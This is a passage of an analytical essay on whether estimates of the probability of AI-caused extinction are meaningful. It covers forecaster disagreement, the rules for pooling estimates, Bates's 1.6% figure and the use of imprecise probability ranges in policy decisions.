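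The spread of estimates would be better evidence that there is no usable probability if experts disagreed more on questions where they have less evidence, and they seem to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. But the pattern could also arise because "misalignment" is a vaguer term than "cybercrime".

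The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* how the scatter could get so large. When people multiply several uncertain quantities with independent errors, the results tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which can span many orders of magnitude. In the six-step chain above, someone who gives every step 80% gets 26%, and someone who gives every step 40% gets 0.4%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two at each step and by a factor of 64 at the end, about the same as the gap between the median at the 2026 summit and the superforecasters' median.

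The differences compound this much only if they all go the same way. If chance decided who was higher at each step, the most likely result would be a fourfold gap, and the chance of a 64-fold gap would be about 3%. Very large gaps therefore suggest that some people are more pessimistic than others about nearly every step in the chain.

The steps may also depend on one another. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each stage. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the correlation between stages, since a candidate who gets through one is probably stronger than he seemed.

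An extinction estimate can also be wrong by almost any factor, because it has no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but a forecaster has no similar way to rule out one in a trillion. In a survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

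But titotal's account also makes the spread weaker evidence of ignorance. If differences of a factor of two at each step can multiply to a factor of 64, forecasters could know a fair amount about every step and still give very different probabilities.

### Reasons a government can explain

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that applies only to governments. They do not object to forecasting as research, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and they hold that in a liberal democracy it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a restriction would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from these models. An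 official who defended it by citing a 10% chance of extinction would have to explain why the figure was not 0.1%.

This argument can hold even if a probability exists. A forecaster's hunch could be accurate and still be useless to a minister who cannot explain it. A minister could also have good reasons for a decision that do not include a number. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and citizens can decide how much that worries them without assigning a probability.

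The principle is harder to apply than it appears, because leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people. If reasonable people can reject an estimate of 10%, they can also reject one of 0.01%, and those who do will be exposed to a risk they never accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Many people would agree, but this rule is about who should bear the harm from a mistake, and it does not help anyone judge how likely the mistake is.

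### The forecasters' replies

Many forecasters deny that a number for a one-off event must be made up. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, gives the example of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Nobody can rerun a presidency to see how often it ends in impeachment, but if events that the group gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, an oil trader who relies on its 17% figure for impeachment will do better in the long run than one who picks a different number. A probability can therefore be useful without an obvious reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and say that they object to AI risk estimates on empirical grounds, not in principle.

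This reply works for questions that are answered within a few years, because those are the questions on which forecasters have shown their skill. Sempere (2023), himself a member of Samotsvety, finds it unclear in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* how far that skill carries over to longer-term predictions. Forecasters who always predict no change do well until something changes. A global catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year will take fifty years on average to arrive, and until it does, forecasters who say nearly 0% will look more accurate than those who say 2%.

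Even short-range questions about AI have been hard to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One failure Alexander mentions came in the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

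One way to extend forecasting skill to extinction is to start with smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard, AIRO, on which four leading AI models forecast harms of increasing severity, up to the death of a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 their median forecast for an AI catastrophe of that size by 2050 was 6%, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford sees an advantage in this approach because we can observe the smaller losses and might learn about larger ones from them, much as we learn about large asteroid impacts from small ones.

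Small asteroid impacts, by contrast, have already happened in their thousands, and even a long record might not be enough. titotal took data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the death tolls followed a clear statistical trend, and extended the trend to the death of everyone. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years, but titotal recommends not taking the number very seriously. The data covered three orders of magnitude, and the trend had to be extended over another seven. If it curved slightly downwards, the answer would be at least a thousand times lower. A record of harms from today's AI would also leave out the systems people fear, because they have not been built.

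The second reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgment about probability, but hide it. Unlike the reply about skill, this one applies fully to extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have only imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, and they have to use these when doing nothing is also an option.

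Suppose a restriction on AI would reduce the value of the future by 1% and halve the chance of losing all of it. A government that maximises expected value should adopt the restriction if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. If it declines, it is acting as though the chance is lower, even if it says the probability is unknown.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some rough judgments of this kind themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they commented that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That puts the highest probability they would call optimistic near 0.015%. They also suspect that the published estimates are inflated. Neither remark is an estimate, but it would be strange to make either one about a probability they knew nothing about.

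However, the reply about hidden judgments has limited force. The government in the example has to decide only whether the chance is above or below 2%. If it follows maximin, it need not decide even that, because it will adopt the restriction however unlikely the catastrophe is. Critics can accuse it of hiding an estimate only if they assume that it should maximise expected value. On Gardiner's version of the rule, it would still have to judge that the catastrophe is a realistic possibility, which seems to be a rough judgment of probability.

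Forecasters also point out that the fit of a reference class is always a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, even for extinction. They describe a spectrum from coin tosses through car accidents to political events, with extinction from AI further along than any of these. But if similarity to past cases declines gradually, the precision of estimates would probably decline gradually too, and it is hard to say at what point they stop being informative. That will depend on their purpose. An estimate too rough to justify a costly law might be good enough for choosing which risks to study.

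### No precise probability and no information

Narayanan and Kapoor show convincingly that nobody can justify to a sceptic a precise probability of extinction from AI. The claim that nobody has any information about the probability is much stronger.

One argument for the stronger claim is that people cannot foresee everything AI might do. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the term "radical uncertainty" to the most advanced AI, meaning that nobody can yet conceive of some of the relevant events. An analyst who cannot list all the routes to catastrophe, or all the things that might prevent it, cannot calculate its probability by adding up the chances of each route. But people often have some idea how likely an outcome is without such a list. titotal could not give anything close to an exact chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year, but knows it is extremely small.

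Alexander argues that we have information about AI as well. He thinks someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he thinks this is because they know quite a lot, including that most technologies do not destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The 50% figure is open to the same objection as Harsanyi's rule, that it depends on how one lists the outcomes. But the walnut comparison does not rely on that figure, and anyone who can rank two risks knows something about their probabilities.

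The estimates may still rest on little evidence. Alexander notes that a fair coin and a completely unfamiliar process can both have a 50% chance of coming up "heads". He does not mind that the number does not show this difference, since anyone can ask how much evidence is behind it. For AI there is not much, and he agrees that these probabilities are "more lightly held" than those for a Mars landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think this lack of evidence makes the numbers unfit for use in policy. They cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for a policymaker, and judge that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

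Those are good reasons to deny that there is a usable probability, but they are not enough to justify maximin, which ignores even rough information about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to apply maximin; they oppose restricting AI development. Suppose the evidence showed only that the chance of catastrophe was between 0.1% and 20%. A government that maximises expected value could not tell whether to adopt the restriction that is worthwhile only above 2%, but it would still take a milder precaution that was worthwhile at 0.05%.

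## The view that the estimates can be combined into one probability

If a restriction is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, a government must still adopt or reject it, even if it cannot tell whether the chance is that high. People who want to combine the forecasters' estimates start from this problem. They regard a probability as a degree of belief, so they think anyone who has to act has one, whether or not they can justify it to a sceptic. They treat the forecasters' estimates as evidence about what that probability should be, and disagreement among forecasters as a reason to consult several of them rather than ignore them all.

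*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who would bet on an event at odds of 1 to 99 and against it at odds of 1 to 9, and so treats its probability as somewhere between 1% and 10%. They could refuse an ordinary bet at any odds in between, but a minister deciding on a law has no such option and needs a way to turn 1% and 10% into one number. The same problem arises when the two numbers come from different experts. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968), Robert Winkler described a decision-maker who knows little about a question, consults experts and has to merge their probabilities before analysing the decision.

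In principle, the decision-maker should treat each forecast as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. That requires knowing how likely each forecaster would be to give each answer if a catastrophe were coming, and if it were not. A forecaster who would say 0.01% in either case provides no information, however expert they are. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this approach natural and perhaps rationally required, but doubt that a group could find or agree on such a detailed model. In practice, people use a formula that needs only the forecasts, a method called pooling.

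### Why averaging helps, and when it fails

Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel. Suppose the evidence supports some small probability, and each forecaster misses it by a factor of about ten, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, an average of 100 estimates will typically miss by a factor of only 1.3, provided it is taken on a logarithmic scale, so that ten times too high cancels ten times too low. Robert Clemen's review *Combining forecasts* (1989), which draws on forecasts whose outcomes people could check, concludes that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy and that simple methods often work well compared with complex ones.

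Errors that forecasters share do not cancel. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has a typical error, on the logarithmic scale, of

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

times that of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasters still miss by a factor of about five. Five forecasters would miss by a factor of about six, so the other 95 add very little. People who forecast AI risk have often read the same arguments, and they have no record of past catastrophes that could expose a mistake they all make. A survey of thousands of them may therefore contain much less information than its size suggests.

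Overlapping evidence also affects what the group should conclude when its members agree. Suppose five forecasters all say 5%. If they have the same evidence and interpret it the same way, the group's answer should be 5%. But if they all started at 1%, and each then found a separate, independent piece of evidence that raised their estimate to 5%, someone who had all five pieces would put the chance at about 97%. If they had instead started at 10%, and separate evidence had lowered each estimate to 5%, the answer would be about 0.3%.

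Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities when experts have separate evidence, with a correction for their shared starting point, and averaging them only when all the evidence is shared. They say mixed cases need more complicated rules. AI risk is surely a mixed case, and nobody has measured how much of the evidence is shared. The choice of method matters because Winkler found in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* that the combined result was quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

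Sometimes no formula can combine forecasts correctly without information about how the forecasters arrived at them. Suppose a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to Ann, Bob and Carol, and the highest card wins. Ann and Bob look only at their own cards, and each says that Carol has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because its holder would have said 0%, so Carol is certain to win. Any average of the two forecasts would still be 50%.

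### Four pooling rules and an invented panel

The main rules for combining estimates can produce very different results when forecasters disagree as much as they do about AI. An invented panel of five people, for example, might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 20% and 95%.

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

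This is the right rule if exactly one forecaster has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. It gives about 24% for the panel. The forecaster who said 95% contributes 19 percentage points, and the other four together contribute less than five.

The **median** is the middle estimate, or halfway between the middle two if the number of forecasters is even. For this panel it is 3%. It doesn't depend on how far the other estimates are from the middle, so the highest forecaster could say 25% or 99.9% without changing it. The median is useful when extreme answers may be careless, and taking medians has improved accuracy in tests. But if the extreme forecasters know something the others don't, the median leaves that knowledge out.

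The **geometric mean of odds** uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule multiplies the forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

p = o/(1 + o)

Combining the forecasts this way assumes that they are equally good judgments of the same evidence, and that each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. The difference between 0.01% and 0.1% therefore counts about as much as the difference between 1% and 9%. The panel's combined probability is about 3.5%.

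**Extremizing** means moving a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

o* = oᵃ

Each forecaster may have evidence the others lack, in which case the group has grounds to be more confident than its average member. Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in *Geometric Pooling* with a coin of unknown bias. One person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. If both started with no view about the bias, their combined evidence, 100 heads in 200 tosses, suggests a roughly fair coin. An arithmetic mean of their beliefs has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and gives very little probability to a fair coin. The geometric pool has one peak, at 50%, but it is as broad as if there had been only 100 tosses. In this example, squaring the pool and rescaling it would make it match the evidence from all 200 tosses.

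It is hard to know how much to extremize. A study of geopolitical forecasts by Ville Satopää and colleagues found that the best power was between 1.161 and 3.921, according to the LessWrong post *Aggregating forecasts*. Applying the lowest of these powers to the panel's 3.5% would give 2%, and applying the highest would give about 0.0002%. Extremizing would be a mistake if the forecasters' evidence were mostly shared, because they would have little extra information to justify the added confidence.

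The table shows how the results change when one forecaster leaves the panel or gives a different answer.

| Rule | All five | Without the 95% forecaster | Without the 0.01% forecaster | With 0.01% changed to exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24% | 6% | 30% | 24% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.7% | 13% | 0 |
| Geometric mean, extremized with a = 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 6% | 0 |

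The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high estimates of an unlikely event and barely responds to low ones. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would stay at 24%, while the geometric mean would fall from 3.5% to 1.4%. Supporters of the geometric mean consider this sensitivity to low estimates an advantage because a forecaster with strong evidence that the danger is tiny can affect the result, but a careless sceptic can affect it just as much.

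If one forecaster answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero even if the other four are nearly certain of catastrophe, because the odds are multiplied together and one of them is zero. A single answer of 100% has the opposite effect. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero. An analyst could assume that they meant some small number, but the result depends heavily on which number the analyst chooses. If the panel's lowest answer were zero and the analyst recorded it as 1%, the geometric mean would be 8%. It would be 1.4% if the analyst recorded one in a million, and 0.4% for one in a billion.

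All of these rules can also give some forecasters more weight than others. Kárný's *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting* notes that there is no common way to choose the weights for geometric pooling, and that most methods are rules of thumb that often treat a weight as a measure of trust. Some analysts set the weights by testing experts on questions with known answers. Using equal weights is also a choice, as is deciding whom to invite. For example, no formula applied to the answers from the 2026 summit could correct for how its participants were selected.

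### No rule has every attractive property

Mathematicians have tried to settle which pooling rule to use by listing properties that a good rule should have and working out which rules have them. One such property is external Bayesianity, which a rule has if pooling the forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as having each forecaster update on that evidence and then pooling. Genest, McConway and Schervish credit the idea to Albert Madansky in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. If a rule lacks this property, someone who controls when evidence is released can influence the group's conclusion.

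The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Suppose the panel learns of evidence that all five forecasters agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they pool their estimates first and then update, their mean of 24% rises to 76%. If they update separately and then pool, the result is 40%. The geometric mean gives 26% in either order. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only geometric pooling, with equal or unequal weights, has the property. On a single yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of forecasters also has it, because shared evidence leaves them in the same order.

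Defenders of the arithmetic mean can answer that the weights should change when evidence arrives. The 95% forecaster thought the new evidence was about 9.5 times as likely as the 0.01% forecaster did, and has therefore gained credibility. If the weights change in proportion, the arithmetic mean gives 76% in either order. This is a good answer if only one of the forecasters has the right model, but it is less convincing if they are all interpreting the same evidence imperfectly.

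The geometric mean has its own defect, because its result can depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 19%, and another gives them 19% and 1%. Both put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%, and pooling their answers to that single question also gives 20%. If the analyst instead pools extinction, disempowerment and "neither" as three separate outcomes, the chance of one of the two disasters comes to about 10%. Harsanyi's rule has a similar weakness.

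Dietrich and List describe a proof that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic means (weighted or not) meet two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, and if all the forecasters agree, the pooled probabilities match theirs. Medians don't qualify because they need not add up to 100% across the outcomes. If three forecasters each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, every outcome has a median of 10%, for a total of 30%.

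Other combinations of requirements have worse consequences. Genest found two appealing conditions that together lead to a rule that ignores everyone's opinion except one person's. Dietrich and List prove in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (2023) that, outside trivial cases, no rule that meets two mild conditions can stop people from pulling the group's probability towards their own by misstating their beliefs. On the invented panel, the forecaster who believes 0.4% could claim one in ten million, and the geometric mean would fall from 3.5% to almost exactly 0.4%. Published p(doom) figures may be especially open to this manipulation, because many of the people who give them also want to influence policy.

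Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the early work and classified the proposed solutions. Nearly thirty years later, Dietrich and List concluded that no single approach suits every case. In their view, one can defend the arithmetic mean as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the group's evidence. That seems too harsh when forecasters hold rival models and at most one is right, since the laws of probability then require averaging over the models.

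### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

The best-known dispute about pooling estimates of AI risk concerns *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked how likely a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be if someone invented AGI. Bates split this question into six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's chain of premises, and respondents estimated the chance of each step, supposing that the earlier ones had happened.

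The average answers ranged from 57% for AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently to 97% for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplied together, they give 18.7%, not far from the average of 23.2% when Bates asked for the overall chance directly. Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers to get one possible value for the risk. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of about 1.6%, and just over half of the results were below 3%.

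The simulation gives low results because low answers affect a product more than high ones. An answer of 10% at any step keeps the total at or below 10%, even if every other answer is 100%. Bates argues that people overlook this when they multiply their best guesses, and so fail to see that the risk is more likely than not to be very low.

Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of aliens. The essay illustrates their point with an example from Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin to decide between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average number is five billion, but there is an even chance that humanity is alone. The average is misleading there because the question is whether any aliens exist. When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, the average is not misleading in this way. If a coin toss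 decides whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance before the toss is 18%, the arithmetic mean.

Critics therefore objected that 1.6% was the wrong summary of Bates's simulation. About 5% of the simulated results put the risk at 50% or more. If those results represent real possibilities with a combined chance of 5%, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the entire 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 results is 9.65%, which is the right figure for anyone who takes the simulation at face value and wants a probability to bet on.

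Another objection is that the simulation mixes different people's answers. Suppose one respondent gives each of the six steps 10%, and another gives each of them 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a simulation chooses between the two people at random at every step, the mean of its results is only 2.6%, because hardly any run takes all six answers from the pessimist. Mixing makes sense if people's errors at different steps are unrelated, but the very large gaps between forecasters suggest that some people are more pessimistic throughout.

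In Bates's survey, mixing had a smaller effect than the choice of mean.

| How the six answers combine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Different respondents' answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The geometric result also depends heavily on a few answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates also had to replace answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and chose 1% and 99%. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

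Bates considers the range of results more important than any average, and advises funders to find out whether the risk is high or low before preparing for something in the middle. That advice is sensible whichever mean one prefers. But the simulated range measures disagreement among 42 people, which may not match the range of values the risk could take. The simulation treats two answers of 50% identically, even if one respondent thinks the evidence seems balanced and the other thinks the true figure must be near 1% or near 99% but cannot tell which. The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on views about AI, whose judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

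### Whether a pooled estimate is usable

A critic could say that these results support the view that no usable probability exists. The two groups' medians in the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, have an arithmetic mean of 10% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 1.7%. A government considering the restriction that is worthwhile above 2% would adopt it using the arithmetic mean and reject it using the geometric mean of odds. If the answer depends on the choice of formula, it is hard to see how the evidence supports it.

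One reply is that people can test the rules for combining estimates. In a comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better.) This is some evidence for the geometric mean, but the differences are small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the rule did.

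The tests are also least informative when forecasters disagree widely, which is when the choice of rule matters most. When all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic and geometric means usually differ by no more than about three percentage points, but on the invented panel they differ by twenty. Learning which rule is better for estimates that range from 0.01% to 95% would require many questions on which forecasters disagreed that much, preferably about rare events. Even then, a rule that worked for one group might not work for another. Extremizing helped with older Metaculus forecasts, which were too cautious, but there was less reason to do it once the forecasters became better calibrated.

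The other reply is that a decision-maker can choose a rule for reasons unrelated to the answer it gives. A government that maximises expected value has a strong reason to use the arithmetic mean. If it thinks that one of several forecasters is right but does not know which, it can calculate the expected value of the restriction using each forecaster's probability and then average the results. When expected value changes in proportion to the probability, as it does in this example, this gives the same result as using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

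Averaging the probabilities first does not suit every decision. Suppose two forecasters put the annual chance of catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, and a planner wants to know how long civilisation can expect to last. The forecasts imply 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives about 5% a year, which implies only about 20 years. It is safer to work out what each forecast implies for the decision and then average the results.

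The sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study, who were still far apart at its end, seem more likely to hold rival models than to be making random errors about the same evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean, at least between the groups, but the government must still decide how much weight to give each. With equal weights, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The restriction is worthwhile as long as the concerned group has more than about a 9.5% chance of being right. An official may find it easier to judge whether that chance is above or below 9.5% than to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, and could defend the judgment by citing the two groups' arguments and past accuracy. If the official thinks the chance could be anything from 2% to 60%, pooling has only moved the uncertainty from the forecasts to the weights.

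## The view that the range itself should stand in for a probability

An official who can't decide how much weight to give each group of forecasters could report a range instead of a single probability. If one group says 0.12% and the other says 20%, the official would report that the chance of catastrophe is somewhere between the two and look for decisions that make sense across the whole range. People who take this view agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the evidence supports no single number, but they think it supports a range and that a range can guide decisions.

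### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians have developed a theory of such ranges called imprecise probability, which describes a person's opinion with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. If every member puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.1%, so does the person, but if the members disagree about whether it is above 2%, the person has no view on whether it is. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

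James Joyce, one of the theory's defenders, thinks an opinion should show how much evidence is behind it. Alexander grants that a single number doesn't show this, but a set of probabilities can. The set for someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses contains only numbers near 50%, while the set for someone who knows nothing about the coin runs from 0% to 100%.

Defenders of single numbers answer that the difference appears when people learn something new. If both people began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, a head on the next toss would move the ignorant person from 50% to 67% and the observer from 50% to 50.5%. This is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-tested coin when the odds are the same.

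The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley thought that weak evidence can make an exact probability a mistake, even for someone with unlimited time to think. Elga (2010) rejects their view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to defend, while a range such as 10% to 80% seems about right.

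A range can be wide because there is little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. The second happens when, for example, two reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. For AI catastrophe, a range of 0.12% to 20% could mean that nobody knows much or that there are strong arguments on both sides.

### From disagreement to a range

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, explain how two forecasters' numbers can become the ends of a range. One meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain in Riga tomorrow, and an equally skilled colleague with the same data gives 55%. The first would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and would also sell one at that price. The second would buy or sell at 55 cents. When they learn of their disagreement, each has reason to think their price may be wrong. Elkin and Wheeler therefore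 have both buy only at 40 cents or less, sell only at 55 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

They also object that averaging can erase a point of agreement between the forecasters. Suppose the meteorologists also disagree about a biased coin, with the first giving heads a 20% chance and the second 60%, but both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their opinions, they will put the chance of rain at 47.5% before the toss and about 51% if the coin lands heads. They should then be willing to pay to see the toss before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd. Paying would make sense, though, if the meteorologist who is right about the coin is also more likely to be right about rain, because heads would then be evidence for the second one's judgment. That link is far-fetched for coins and weather but less so for AI,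 where a correct forecast about next year's systems might be a reason to trust the same person about catastrophe.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana give another reason to keep the range in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. Following Levi, they distinguish the agreement a group may reach by the end of an inquiry from the common ground it needs at the start. People investigating AI risk together should begin by ruling out only what all of them rule out. If they adopted the average of 10%, they would settle the question before doing any research, and on a number that neither side believes. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's method keeps every expert's probabilities and all the weighted averages of them. For these two groups, that is every value from 0.12% to 20%.

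This method has several properties that no averaging formula has all at once. The range for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and experts who all agree get their own opinion back. The result is also the same whether they update on shared evidence before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, that order can change the result, and the geometric mean for one event can depend on the experts' probabilities for other events. If the invented panel, with estimates from 0.01% to 95%, learned of evidence ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, its range would become 0.1% to 99.5% in either order.

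But the range ignores much of what the experts know. If the panelist who said 3% made a discovery that justified 30%, the panel's range would stay the same. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this kind of result, because a discovery that only one person has made is not yet common ground. That is reasonable for people starting a joint inquiry, but a government wants to use all the evidence, including what only one expert has seen.

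Agreement between experts can also make a range too narrow. If five forecasters all say 5%, they produce a range that contains only 5%, however weak their evidence. The evidence about the half-seen die allows any chance of a star from 1/6 to 4/6, but if the only two players asked said 1/3 and 5/12, their range would cover a small part of that. The range of expert opinion is therefore a poor substitute for the range that the evidence supports, unless the experts are varied enough to represent every reasonable interpretation of that evidence.

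### Who belongs in the set

Inviting more experts creates the opposite problem. The range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, so another forecaster can widen it but never narrow it, and a government that consults more people can seem to know less. The answers from the 2026 summit would give a range of 5% to 95%, and a range that included everyone who has published a p(doom) would exclude almost no probabilities.

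Elkin and Wheeler do not think every outlier must count. If nine of ten equally qualified people agree, they say, it may be reasonable for the tenth to give way. The case for giving way is strongest when the nine reached their views independently.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin offer a more general solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. They rank probabilities by reliability and drop those below a threshold. On the invented panel, excluding the 95% forecaster would lower the top of the range to 20%, and also excluding the 0.01% forecaster would raise the bottom to 0.4%. A government considering a restriction that is worthwhile above 2% still would not know whether to adopt it. It would also have had to judge whom to trust, as it would when choosing weights for an average, though the judgment is a little easier here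 because it only has to decide whether to include each forecaster.

A very wide range also makes it hard to learn. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, Bayes' rule will leave it there whatever the evidence. One forecaster who answers exactly zero would keep the bottom of the range at zero permanently. Ranges that stop short of the extremes do move, but they may need a lot of evidence. To bring the whole 0.12% to 20% range below 2%, the government would need evidence about 12 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. For the 0.01% to 95% range, the evidence would have to be about 930 times as probable. Elkin (2017) broadly favours the approach in *Imprecise probability in epistemology*, but concedes that it has shortcomings when people reason from imprecise starting points.

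### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities may turn down free money. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 10% to 80% and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

A person with an exact probability who maximises expected value will always take at least one of the bets, because A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60% and B does if it is above 40%. For the person with the range, A's expected value could be anything from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and B's anything from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If they are allowed to refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative, they can refuse both and gain nothing.

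A stricter rule would prevent this, but Elga thinks the obvious ones fail. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, and pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But evidence too weak to justify an exact probability also seems too weak to justify an exact price. The person could instead narrow the range after refusing Bet A, so that Bet B becomes attractive, but refusing a bet gives them no evidence about the weather. They could also resolve to take Bet B if they refuse Bet A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently because they have already refused another bet.

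In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga later conceded that one rule escapes the argument. Under this rule, a person judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range and foresees that they will judge the next choice the same way. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value of −$7.50, and they will end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because the pair guarantees $5, so they accept A. The rule gives odd results in other cases, and sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

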